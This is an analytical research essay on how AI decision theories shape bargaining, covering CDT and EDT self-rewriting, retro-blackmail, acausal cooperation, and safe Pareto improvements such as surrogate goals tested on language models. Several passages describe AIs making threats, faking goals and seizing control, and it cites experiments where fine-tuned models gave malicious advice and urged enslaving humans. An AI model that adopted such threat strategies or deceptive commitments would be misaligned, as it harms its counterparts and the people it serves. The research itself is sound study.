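In general, then, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whichever policy would have the best effects if adopted at that moment, and would stick to it from then on. People often call the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". It does well in problems like Newcomb's that begin after the rewrite, but still does badly in those that began earlier.

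For example, suppose an AI rewrites itself in 2040 and later faces two of Newcomb's predictors, each 99% accurate. The first reads its code in 2041. The second copied its code in 2039 and uses the copy to predict what the AI will eventually do. The AI takes one box from the first predictor, for an average of $990,000, and both boxes from the second, for an average of $11,000. Even if the second predictor waits until 2050 to fill the boxes, the AI still takes both, because nothing it did in 2040 could have changed a copy made in 2039.

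The rewritten agent isn't an EDT agent either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take only one box in Newcomb's problem and one to refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It would accept the first if it took effect before the prediction, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. It would reject the second, because refraining from smoking has no effect on whether someone has the lesion.

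A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself early, before many others have modelled it. But it will adopt whichever policy looks best given its beliefs at the time. If it wrongly believes that most other agents will give in to large demands, it may commit itself to making such demands. Rewriting itself early can therefore fix one weakness while creating another, much as committing early can in a commitment race.

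### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show that a CDT agent can refuse a repair it needs. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict the AI from its code has written a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once she releases the virus, the AI can stop it only by paying her $100 million within a day. She doesn't want to lose money, so she releases it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

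Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so she releases the virus. If the AI learns of the danger before she reads its code, it can rewrite itself to refuse. She will then see from the code that it would refuse, and she will not release the virus.

In the version called retro-blackmail, the researcher has the AI's original code. The AI can still rewrite itself before she decides what to do, and she takes this into account. The AI would do best as the kind of agent that rewrites itself to refuse, because the researcher could work that out from the original code and would not release the virus.

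But a CDT agent reasons that rewriting its code can't affect what she finds in the original. If she concludes that the agent will pay, she will release the virus anyway, and an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If she concludes that it will refuse, she won't release the virus and the rewrite achieves nothing. So the agent concludes that the rewrite can't help and might lose it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent could be willing to pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the rewrite.

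Offering the rewrite before the researcher steals the code wouldn't help, because the original code already exists and a later change can't alter it. Only the AI's makers can make the original code produce an agent that refuses, and only before they finish writing it.

Soares and Fallenstein identify two separate changes that a CDT agent would need, both of which UDT includes. The agent would have to choose whole policies instead of single acts, and it would have to treat its choice as fixing the output of its decision procedure, as an FDT agent does.

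| When the researcher releases the virus | CDT | CDT that chooses whole policies | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| After predicting the AI from its current code | pays | refuses | refuses |
| After predicting the AI from its original code | pays | pays | refuses |

The entries show what each agent would do if it found that the virus was out. The agents that refuse would normally never be in that position.

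A CDT agent might escape this trap if the researcher makes her prediction by running the original code, because the AI then can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose it cares about the real AI's money either way, and expects the real AI to pay. If it is the simulation, refusing prevents the attack and saves $100 million. If it is the real AI, refusing loses an extra $50 million. It should therefore refuse if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that it is the simulation. This reasoning doesn't work if the researcher proves theorems about the code without running it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether different beliefs about its own place in the world could lead a CDT agent to the policy that looked best in advance.

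### A distant civilisation that predicts the AI from its origins

The same reasoning applies to a civilisation that has never received a signal from Earth. It might infer that planets like ours often produce technological species, that many of these species build AIs, and that a certain share of those AIs start out with CDT. It could then predict how such AIs would behave after rewriting themselves, and decide whether to do anything to promote the AIs' values.

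An AI that began with CDT can't causally influence this prediction, however early it rewrites itself, so it would choose a policy that gives such a civilisation nothing. If the civilisation predicts this correctly, it has no reason of its own to help. As with ECL, greater intelligence wouldn't change the AI's decision.

Civilisations that can observe each other are in an intermediate position. Suppose an AI on Earth rewrites itself, and light from Earth takes 1,000 years to reach a neighbouring civilisation. If the neighbour commits to a policy before it can see signs of the rewrite, it has to rely on older evidence, and the rewritten AI will treat the neighbour's expectations as fixed. If the neighbour instead waits to see how the AI behaves, the AI has an ordinary causal reason to become trustworthy.

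The AI may not know which evidence its neighbour used. Suppose it would lose 10 units by keeping an unenforceable promise, but gain 30 if the neighbour expected it to keep the promise. When it rewrites itself, it should adopt a policy of keeping such promises only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the rewrite will cause the neighbour to expect this. The chance would be well above one in three if the neighbour could inspect the AI's current code at the border, but below it if the neighbour had settled its policy towards all AIs from planets like Earth a million years ago.

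Rivals on Earth would usually model each other's recent versions, so an AI's original decision theory should matter much less in their dealings. But a rival might have stolen an early version and still use it to predict the current one. An AI that began with CDT would have no reason to resist retro-blackmail by that rival, even if it had learned to bargain well with everyone else.

### What an EDT agent would change

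EDT agents have a different weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an AI has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts from the AI's code whether it would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends it a message asking for the money in two situations: if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

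An EDT agent that reads the message pays. Paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent expects to lose only $100 million. Refusing would be evidence of a scandal, which would mean a loss of $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, because it either has already happened or hasn't.

An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from the rare scandals. An agent that would refuse receives the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. A CDT agent refuses without needing to rewrite itself.

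An EDT agent that foresaw the scheme would want to bind itself to refuse, so EDT also recommends its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein claim, correctly but in a single sentence, that EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT and for similar reasons. However, EDT and CDT agents would rewrite themselves differently. An EDT agent would benefit from binding itself even after the researcher had read its code and written the message, as long as it hadn't learned whether she had sent one. It would regard its decision to bind itself as evidence that she had predicted a refusal.

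For the same reason, an EDT agent would probably accept the rewrite that protects against retro-blackmail. If it rewrites itself to refuse the blackmail, this is evidence that the researcher predicted it would do so when she studied its original code. It would decline the rewrite only if it already knew her prediction.

When a CDT agent rewrites itself, the result is limited by which predictions it could still influence at the time. For an EDT agent, the limit is what it already knew. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before learning much about distant civilisations can keep its reasons to cooperate with them as it learns more, but rewriting itself after learning what a particular civilisation has decided doesn't restore its reasons to cooperate with that civilisation.

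The table compares what three agents would do about an unenforceable deal that would benefit both sides. It assumes that the first two rewrote themselves as soon as they could.

| How the other side predicts the AI | Began with CDT | Began with EDT | Began with UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads its code after the rewrite | keeps the deal | keeps the deal | keeps the deal |
| Studies a copy of its original code | breaks the deal | keeps it, unless it already knew the prediction | keeps the deal |
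| Forecasts from its planet's early history | breaks the deal | keeps it if its choice is strong enough evidence about the forecast | keeps it if the forecast depends on how it reasons |

### Whether more intelligence would correct the rest

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites Cooper and co-authors for the claim that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. It doesn't restate their argument, but the blackmail cases show how the claim could be true. The agenda then asks whether the way future AIs bargain might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

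An AI can discover that its beliefs about physics are wrong by checking its predictions, but it can't test a decision theory in quite the same way. Suppose a CDT agent finds that it has lost $100 million to retro-blackmail while a UDT agent has lost nothing. The CDT agent can accept these figures and still deny that it made a mistake. It will say that the researcher treated the UDT agent better from the start, and that by the time she released the virus, paying was the best option left.

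DiGiovanni and Clifton argue more generally that one can't choose between decision theories just by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing well under uncertainty. Some decision theories could still be better than others, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that losing money so predictably is itself a sign of error. But an agent that accepts only CDT's standard of success has no reason to agree with them.

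Others expect more agreement. A commenter on *Why Reflective Stability is Important* suggested that if one decision theory is more rational, AIs that start with different theories might converge on it as they improve themselves. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant compared decision theories to values, on which there is no reason to expect all intelligent beings to agree. Another compared them to the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. Agents that start with different probabilities often come to agree as they learn more, but an agent that gives something a probability of zero will never come to believe it. On this view, superintelligences might end up in a few groups that each use a similar theory, with perhaps nearly all real minds in a single group.

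Whether an AI keeps its first decision theory depends largely on how strictly it applies that theory. The retro-blackmail argument assumes an agent that uses CDT to evaluate every change to itself. People don't reason like this. A philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for 20 years can read a new argument and change her mind without first calculating whether the change will have good effects. An AI that learned to reason from human writing might be similar. If it treats its decision theory as an open question, it could reject CDT because it finds the retro-blackmail case convincing, though it could also be convinced by a bad argument. Such an AI would keep its way of judging philosophical arguments even if its decision theory changed, and designers can influence how it judges them without choosing a decision theory for it.

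### Whether competition would select for acausal reasoning

Even if AIs don't correct their own decision theories, competition might select for better ones. AIs that cooperate with their copies and resist blackmail could outperform those that don't, and designers would build more of the successful kind. DiGiovanni argues that such selection need not favour decision theories that recognise acausal influence. One reason to agree is that training can reward different behaviour depending on how it assigns credit.

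Take two copies of an AI that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects. Each copy cooperates with probability *x*. The average payoff to each is

3*x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 + 2*x*

If designers train many AIs, let each play against its own copies and keep the ones with the highest average scores, they will select for cooperation. An AI that always cooperates scores 3, and one that always defects scores 1.

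But suppose the designers train a single AI by rewarding each copy's acts separately. When the other copy cooperates with probability *x*, cooperating earns 3*x* on average and defecting earns 4*x* + (1 − *x*) = 3*x* + 1. Defecting always earns 1 more, so training makes it more common until both copies always defect. The designers could get opposite results from the same AI and the same game without thinking about decision theory.

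Selection can also act only on benefits that come back to the AI or its makers. No designer or customer will see any gains from cooperating with civilisations beyond reach. Suppose two AIs on Earth start with equal resources that grow at the same rate, but one gives up 1% of its resources each year for the sake of the values of distant civilisations. After a century, it will have only about 37% as much as the other. If the larger AI can then take over the smaller one, competition will remove the trait.

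An AI that cares about distant civilisations could avoid being outcompeted by competing as hard as any other AI until its position is secure, and only then helping them. Competition would neither remove its decision theory nor produce it, because the theory wouldn't affect its behaviour while the competition lasted. An AI with a decisive lead could therefore keep whatever attitude to acausal cooperation it had at the start.

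### Solve decision theory first, or leave it to the AI

People working on AI safety in the 2000s already disagreed about whether humans had to settle decision theory before building advanced AI. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made decision theory a priority. Wei Dai recalls a worry that an AI with the wrong theory could give in to acausal threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs, and that any of these might be catastrophic.

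Eli Tyre finds this reason surprising. The institute expected the first AI capable of improving itself to be full of flaws, which it would find and fix on its way to superintelligence. Tyre asks why it wouldn't fix a flawed decision theory too. Researchers could already see how a poor theory would leave an AI open to exploitation, so an AI at least as capable should also see it. He also considers these dangers exotic compared with the danger that an AI seizes control.

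Soares and Fallenstein had addressed the same question in 2014. They agreed that an intelligent system would have reasons to improve the way it makes decisions, and could remove much of the bad behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend. But it would judge each change by the standard it already had, and retro-blackmail shows that a system using CDT's standard can reject a valuable change. Their argument shows that some flaws would remain, but not that these would be catastrophic.

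In a 2018 discussion, Michael Cohen gave a probability of more than 99% that a superintelligence with good goals and CDT would still lead to a very good future. Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If a UDT or FDT agent models an AI that began with CDT and predicts that the AI's successors will always give in, the agent can refuse any offer below $9.99.

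The CDT agent could build a successor that insists on $5, but it expects the other side to have already fixed its demand, based on a model that the successor can't influence. It therefore expects a successor that insists to get nothing and one that gives in to get a cent. So it builds one that gives in, as the other side predicted.

The first of Cohen's two main objections was that it isn't clear which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent. Some humans reason like CDT agents, and if that were enough to make everything they built count as a descendant, an AI they designed to follow FDT would be just as exploitable. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build and that others could recognise. Another participant pointed out that the agent could conceal its history, so the exploiter would also need to find out where it came from. This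 seems feasible for an AI that has studied its rival for years, but much harder for a civilisation that knows its rival only from a distance.

Cohen's second objection was that the first superintelligence could prevent any rival on Earth from arising, so its weakness in bargaining would never matter. This objection is strong if one project has a decisive lead, but it doesn't cover a later meeting with another civilisation, or trades with agents the superintelligence never meets.

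Yudkowsky thought that designers might safely use causal decision theory in their first advanced AI if they limited the AI enough. It would have a bounded task, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and would think only about things fairly close in space, time and probability. It wouldn't be superintelligent in every field or free to rewrite itself. He still wanted researchers to understand the decision theories that improve on causal decision theory first, because otherwise they wouldn't know which kinds of thinking the AI had to avoid.

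He was more sceptical about asking an AI to solve the problem. In 2012 he wrote that philosophical questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and that more computing power doesn't help. If designers don't know how to recognise a correct decision theory, they can't be confident that an AI has found one.

Dai now prefers to leave the question to the AI, as long as it can do philosophy well. Any decision theory humans devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, so he would have an AI use its computing power on philosophy before it relied heavily on any one theory. He worries more about the AI making a subtler mistake than about it choosing CDT. For instance, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to a one-sided deal.

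Dai's proposal that an AI put off choosing a decision theory can work only if nobody forces the AI to bargain in the meantime and its designers have somehow taught it to reason carefully about philosophy. The proposal also does not solve the retro-blackmail problem, because others can predict how an undecided AI will eventually decide.

In his agenda, DiGiovanni recommends preparing for part of the work without trying to finish it. He thinks it is important to work out which attitudes to decision theory matter most, but more urgent to prevent AIs and their makers from closing off good ways of bargaining. He would like to hand the question about attitudes to future AI research assistants. He and his colleagues have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some narrower tasks.

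In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans a benchmark to test which research tasks AIs can do reliably, including spotting where a document confuses two similar concepts and finding errors in a theoretical claim. It also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain a subtle mistake. This is a sensible response to Yudkowsky's objection, since people can often check individual steps in an argument before they know the final answer. This approach would fail if AIs became more persuasive faster than people became better at checking their arguments.

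### How early traits could persist

Even if an early AI's decision theory doesn't last intact, its values could produce some of the same behaviour in an encounter. If designers gave a CDT agent a strong desire to keep its promises for their own sake, it would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching town, because it would rather lose $1,000 than break its word. An agent normally has reason to protect its values, since a successor with different values would do less to achieve what the agent wants now. Designers who care about honest bargaining may therefore have more lasting influence if they make the AI value honesty for its own sake, rather than only as a method to use while it is effective.

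But bargaining can give an AI a reason to change its values. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an AGI might modify its goals to get better at cooperating, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. The change would influence other agents only if they could at least partly observe the new goals. The three suggest that in a very competitive environment, AGIs that began with different goals might end up with nearly the same ones.

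In the dispute where war is worth 48 of the 100 units to A and 32 to B, A could rewrite itself to hate unequal treatment so much that it would rather fight than accept less than 65. If B can verify this, B does better to accept 35 than to fight. A then gets 17 units more than war is worth to it, and its new preference may rarely affect anything else it does. But if B has made a similar change before learning of A's, both sincerely prefer war to any deal the other would accept. In that case, changing goals to bargain better is as dangerous as any other early commitment.

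The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to values and decision theories as commitments, including a resolution to follow updateless decision theory (UDT) from now on. Commitments are the most direct way for an early AI to influence an encounter, because they are meant to restrict later versions of the AI that might know better. For example, an AI could hand a negotiation to a smaller system that must follow fixed instructions, and let the other side audit those instructions. If the instructions include no way to cancel them, the system will negotiate the same way even if the AI later discovers a better decision theory. Developers can have a similar effect by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, since the ban might outlast the humans who could approve a change.

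The agenda suggests that companies could include good material on bargaining in their models' training data, but training data can also affect behaviour in ways nobody intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code. Some of the resulting models also gave malicious advice and claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and the most affected ones gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. A model might similarly pick up a habit of making threats from data unrelated to negotiation. The experiments don't show whether such a habit would survive much longer training, let alone a technological singularity.

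AIs that help build their successors could pass on their attitudes more systematically. They may write the training examples, grade the answers and decide which version to keep. If an AI that reasons like a CDT agent grades answers about Newcomb's problem, it will tend to give lower grades to successors that take one box.

The number of generations also matters. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of passing a bargaining habit on to its successor, and a lost habit never returns. The habit then has a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. If the chance of passing it on is 99%, the habit has a 90% chance of surviving ten generations but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Imperfect copying alone is therefore unlikely to preserve a habit through many redesigns. The habit is much more likely to last if an early generation makes it permanent, or if every generation checks the next against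 the same standard and corrects any departures.

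## Ways to limit the harm when bargaining fails

Designers can't be sure which bargaining habits will last until an encounter, and even good bargainers may sometimes fail to agree, so designers could also try to make failure less destructive. An agreement to use weaker weapons might help, but it can backfire, because parties with less to fear from conflict may demand more.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) as a way around this problem. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if it does so however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the idea roughly as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if the harm were unchanged.

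### Cheaper conflict without bolder demands

Suppose A and B each send an AI delegate to negotiate a dispute over 100 units. Each delegate can demand 60 or yield. If both demand 60, A and B fight a war that leaves each with 20.

| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| A yields | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each side can also hold back its most destructive weapons. If both do, a war leaves each with 35 instead of 20. But if only one does, it ends up with 5 and the other gets 90. Each side therefore does better by using all its weapons, whatever the other does, so both use them all.

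This is a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both delegates behave alike, each demands one time in three, and they fight one time in nine. If A and B agree to limit their weapons and change nothing else, war becomes less frightening, so each delegate demands two times in three, and they fight four times in nine. Both sides do worse on average than they did with the more destructive weapons.

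To turn the agreement into an SPI, A and B also instruct their delegates to treat a limited war as if it left each side with only 20. The delegates then face the same choice as before and should demand just as often.

| Arrangement | Chance that each side demands | Chance of war | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons | 1/3 | 1/9 | 46.7 |
| Limited weapons | 2/3 | 4/9 | 43.3 |
| Limited weapons, with delegates told to treat war as before | 1/3 | 1/9 | 48.3 |

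The benefit doesn't depend on this particular equilibrium. Delegates still make any deal they would have made otherwise, and if they would have fought, they still fight but do less damage. A and B therefore don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on how likely war is. If each is confident that the other will yield, neither will accept a 50-50 compromise, but both can accept the SPI.

Formally, one game is an SPI on another if two things hold. Whatever outcome the parties would have reached in the original game, the corresponding outcome in the new game must be at least as good for everyone. For at least one possible outcome, it must also be better for someone. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two assumptions to work out which outcomes correspond:

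- Nobody chooses an option that is worse than some other option whatever the others do. In the example, this rules out limiting one's weapons without an agreement.
- The parties play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. This means that each party's payoffs in one game equal its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

The assumption about structure is reasonable for a delegate that really pursues the goals in its instructions, but less so for one that knows how bad a limited war would actually be and lets this affect its decisions. Each side must also be able to check that the other's delegate has received the new instructions.

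### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann suggested a similar approach to threats in 2017, using surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats towards something whose loss does little real harm.

Suppose B owns a habitat worth 40 units. A threatens to destroy it unless B hands over 15 units, and A would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat. B's AI gives in 70% of the time, and A carries out the threat the other 30%. On average, A gains 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 5 = 9 units, and B loses 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 22.5.

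B now puts a useless metal sphere into an empty orbit and makes its AI care as much about the sphere as about the habitat. A would also lose 5 by destroying the sphere. If A threatens the sphere instead, B's AI still gives in 70% of the time, so A still gains 9. But B now loses only 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, because a failed threat destroys nothing of value.

A will accept this switch only if it expects to do at least as well by threatening the sphere. If the two threats are equally good for A, it might still choose the habitat, so B could make the sphere slightly easier to destroy. If destroying the sphere lowered A's payoff by 4, threatening it would bring A 9.3 on average.

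B could instead give in less often to threats against the habitat. If it gave in only 60% of the time, A would gain 7 from those threats. However, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) that this could harm B if A ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence. In the example, B's average loss from threats against the habitat would rise from 22.5 to 25.

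A must also believe that B's AI really cares about the sphere. B has a reason to fake this, since B loses nothing if A destroys the sphere. And A must want only the concession, because if destroying the habitat would also weaken B before a war, a threat against the sphere is a poor substitute.

When these conditions hold, a surrogate goal has an advantage over refusing threats, because it doesn't make A worse off, so A has no reason to resist it. B also doesn't need to estimate how likely A is to make threats, as it would if it offered A a fixed payment to leave B alone.

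In principle, surrogate goals could work even between agents that never exchange a signal. Suppose A threatens to fill part of its own region with something B hates. B could adopt a policy of responding the same way if A instead threatened to build harmless monuments that take as many resources. For this to work, A would have to predict this policy as reliably as it predicts B's response to the original threat.

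### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to this threat as often as the unmodified model gives in to the original one.

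They compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on examples that pair threats to burn money with responses suited to ordinary threats.
- **A three-step procedure** uses separate prompts. The model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten text in a new context that need not mention surrogate goals.
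- **The three-step procedure with a fine-tuned translator** works in the same way, but a specially trained model does the rewriting.

The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and estimated the squared difference between its chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse.

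A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what a model does when nobody is making a threat. To check this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning, for example in a bush fire. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the model's choices.

| Method | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
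| Single prompt, with the model reasoning in writing first | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The single prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it lowered those of Claude 3 Opus, apparently because the model refused more questions. In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

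These models are now several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. The researchers had to adjust their prompts. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others often gave in to pointless threats, which would have made the test uninformative. The experiment also did not include a threatener who had to decide whether to switch targets.

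In the three-step procedure, the model that decides whether to give in doesn't need to know that the threat is harmless. The researchers worried that a model that knew this might be less willing to give in. A superintelligence would know that the metal sphere was worthless, so it would need a firm commitment to respond as if the sphere had value. A might also find a separate translation step easier to inspect than the goals of B's whole AI, though A would still have to check that B's AI couldn't bypass that step.

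### Programs that renegotiate

AIs that can read each other's code can build an SPI into the programs that bargain for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes renegotiation programs. Each consists of a default program, which bargains as its owner would have anyway, and a rule that replaces wasteful outcomes with better ones.

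Take the earlier dispute in which A insists on 60 units, B insists on 42, and a war would leave them with 48 and 32. Suppose both programs contain a rule that replaces war with a lottery for the undamaged 100 units, with a 60% chance for A. A's program works as follows:

1. It reads B's program and checks whether that is a renegotiation program too.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other. Here, they would fight.
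3. It compares what A's rule and B's rule would put in place of this outcome.
4. If both rules give the same replacement, it plays A's part in it. Here, they hold the lottery, which is worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average.
5. If the replacements differ, it does what A's default program would have done against B's default. Here, it fights.
6. If B's program isn't a renegotiation program, it simply runs A's default program against it.

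DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, if it is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The proof holds even if the two sides are wrong about each other's demands. But an opponent that saw willingness to renegotiate as weakness and demanded more because of it would violate the condition.

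Step 5 leaves the two sides with another bargaining problem. A may want the lottery, while B wants to split the savings from avoiding war evenly, which would give B 42 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It is less serious than the original dispute, because if the two can't agree on an improvement, they end up where they would have been without one, though that may still be a war.

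DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list several replacements it would accept, depending on what the other program would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They argue that each side can safely list outcomes that give the other no more than its worst efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative would help one side without harming the other.)

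In the game where each delegate demands 60 or yields, the worst efficient outcome for either side is the 40 it gets by yielding to a demand. If both demand 60, A can agree to replace war with any outcome that gives B exactly 40 and itself at least 40, and B can do the reverse. The only outcome both accept is 40 each, which leaves 20 units unused. Each side gets more than the 20 it would get from war, but no more than it would have got by yielding.

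The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly, and the programs always finish running.
- Each side is certain that the other won't punish it for renegotiating, or withdraw other offers because it has added these outcomes to its list.
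- When adding an outcome makes no difference to what a side expects to get, it adds the outcome.
- If the overlap grows to include outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the shared rule doesn't pick something worse for anyone.

The guarantee's value depends on how bad it would be to concede. If A could demand all 100 units, B's worst efficient outcome would be zero, which is worse than war, so the guarantee would add nothing. The guarantee helps most when conflict is much worse than surrender. For example, if one side would trigger a doomsday device after a failed negotiation, renegotiation could at least let the two sides fight without it.

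### Promises that others can check afterwards

Changing a delegate's goals is convincing only if the other side can see how the delegate makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for SPIs that rely on promises about behaviour, which others can check afterwards.

In the main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or just make an announcement. If only one country claims the whole seaway, international outrage helps its rival. So by default, both claim only the disputed part and play Chicken over whether to send their navies.

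If both expect their rival to back down, each expects a payoff of about 5. No single plan can satisfy them both, because their payoffs can total at most 7. They can instead agree to play a "token game". Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", they reveal their choices together, and they carry out the plan they promised in advance for that combination.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What they then do |
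|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% chance that both claim the disputed part by announcement; otherwise both claim everything, and a coin decides which one sends its navy |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim everything; the first sends its navy with probability 2/3, and otherwise the second does |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Even chance of war or of two announcements |

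Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4.) Since the token game has the same structure as the original, each country should write down what it would otherwise have done. No outcome is worse for either country than it would have been in the original game.

In a token game, neither side has to understand how the other thinks. They need only a trustworthy source of random numbers, which cryptography can provide, and a way to punish broken promises, such as courts or loss of reputation. This makes token games better suited to rivals on Earth than to civilisations at a frontier. Even on Earth, the two sides might be tempted to break some promises together. If both write "navy" and the random draw calls for war, both would rather not fight. But if they expect to cancel the war, writing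 "navy" becomes less risky, and the token game no longer has the same structure as the original.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament, in which parties promise not to use certain options. Deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Alternatively, each party could prove what it would have done by default, and all of them could commit to a better plan based on that. If every party can do this, an SPI exists whenever the game could otherwise end inefficiently. AIs with readable code might be able to prove this, but they would again have to reveal how they decide.

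### How often these improvements exist

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) estimates how often different kinds of commitment make an SPI possible, using 50,000 randomly generated two-player games for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. The table gives percentages of all the games.

| Kind of commitment | An SPI exists | SPIs can help only one side | Both can gain but prefer different SPIs |
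|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Delegates with changed goals, plus payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, with promises to destroy some of one's own gains | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Token game, plus payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make SPIs much more common, especially in token games. But in most games where a token game with payments works, only one side can gain, so the other has no positive reason to take part. Payments also make the choice between SPIs more contentious, because the sides can argue over how much one should pay the other.

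Random games are a poor guide to how often SPIs would be available in real disputes, which have more structure. In the game where each side demands 60 or yields, the payoffs in every peaceful outcome already add up to 100. A token game with payments can't improve on that game, because any change that preserved its structure would make some peaceful outcome worse for one side. Changing the delegates' goals still works, because only their instructions need to keep the original structure.

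An outsider can help in such cases. A and B promise to divide the 100 units peacefully, whatever happens in a token game. If both write "demand" in the game, each keeps 20, the amount it would have had after a war, and the holder of a certificate gets the other 60. Before playing, A and B sell the certificate to the outsider and share the price.

A buyer who expects both sides to write "demand" one time in nine should pay up to 60 ÷ 9, or about 6.7 units. At that price, A and B each get an extra 3.3 units, which raises their average from 46.7 to 50, the same as if they always split the resources evenly. War never happens, but each side still has the same reasons to demand or yield.

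The scheme works only if the buyer can't influence the game. A and B mustn't commit to aggressive play before the sale, since this would raise the price. They also mustn't learn the price until after they have played, because it would reveal how the buyer expects them to play. If no outsider will estimate the odds, two pairs of rivals can swap certificates. Earth may have suitable buyers and someone to make A and B pay, but two civilisations at a frontier might have neither.

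### Would cheaper conflict encourage larger demands?

An SPI improves on whatever bargaining policies the parties choose, but it may also influence their choice. Economists call this moral hazard. People take more risks when they don't expect to suffer the full consequences.

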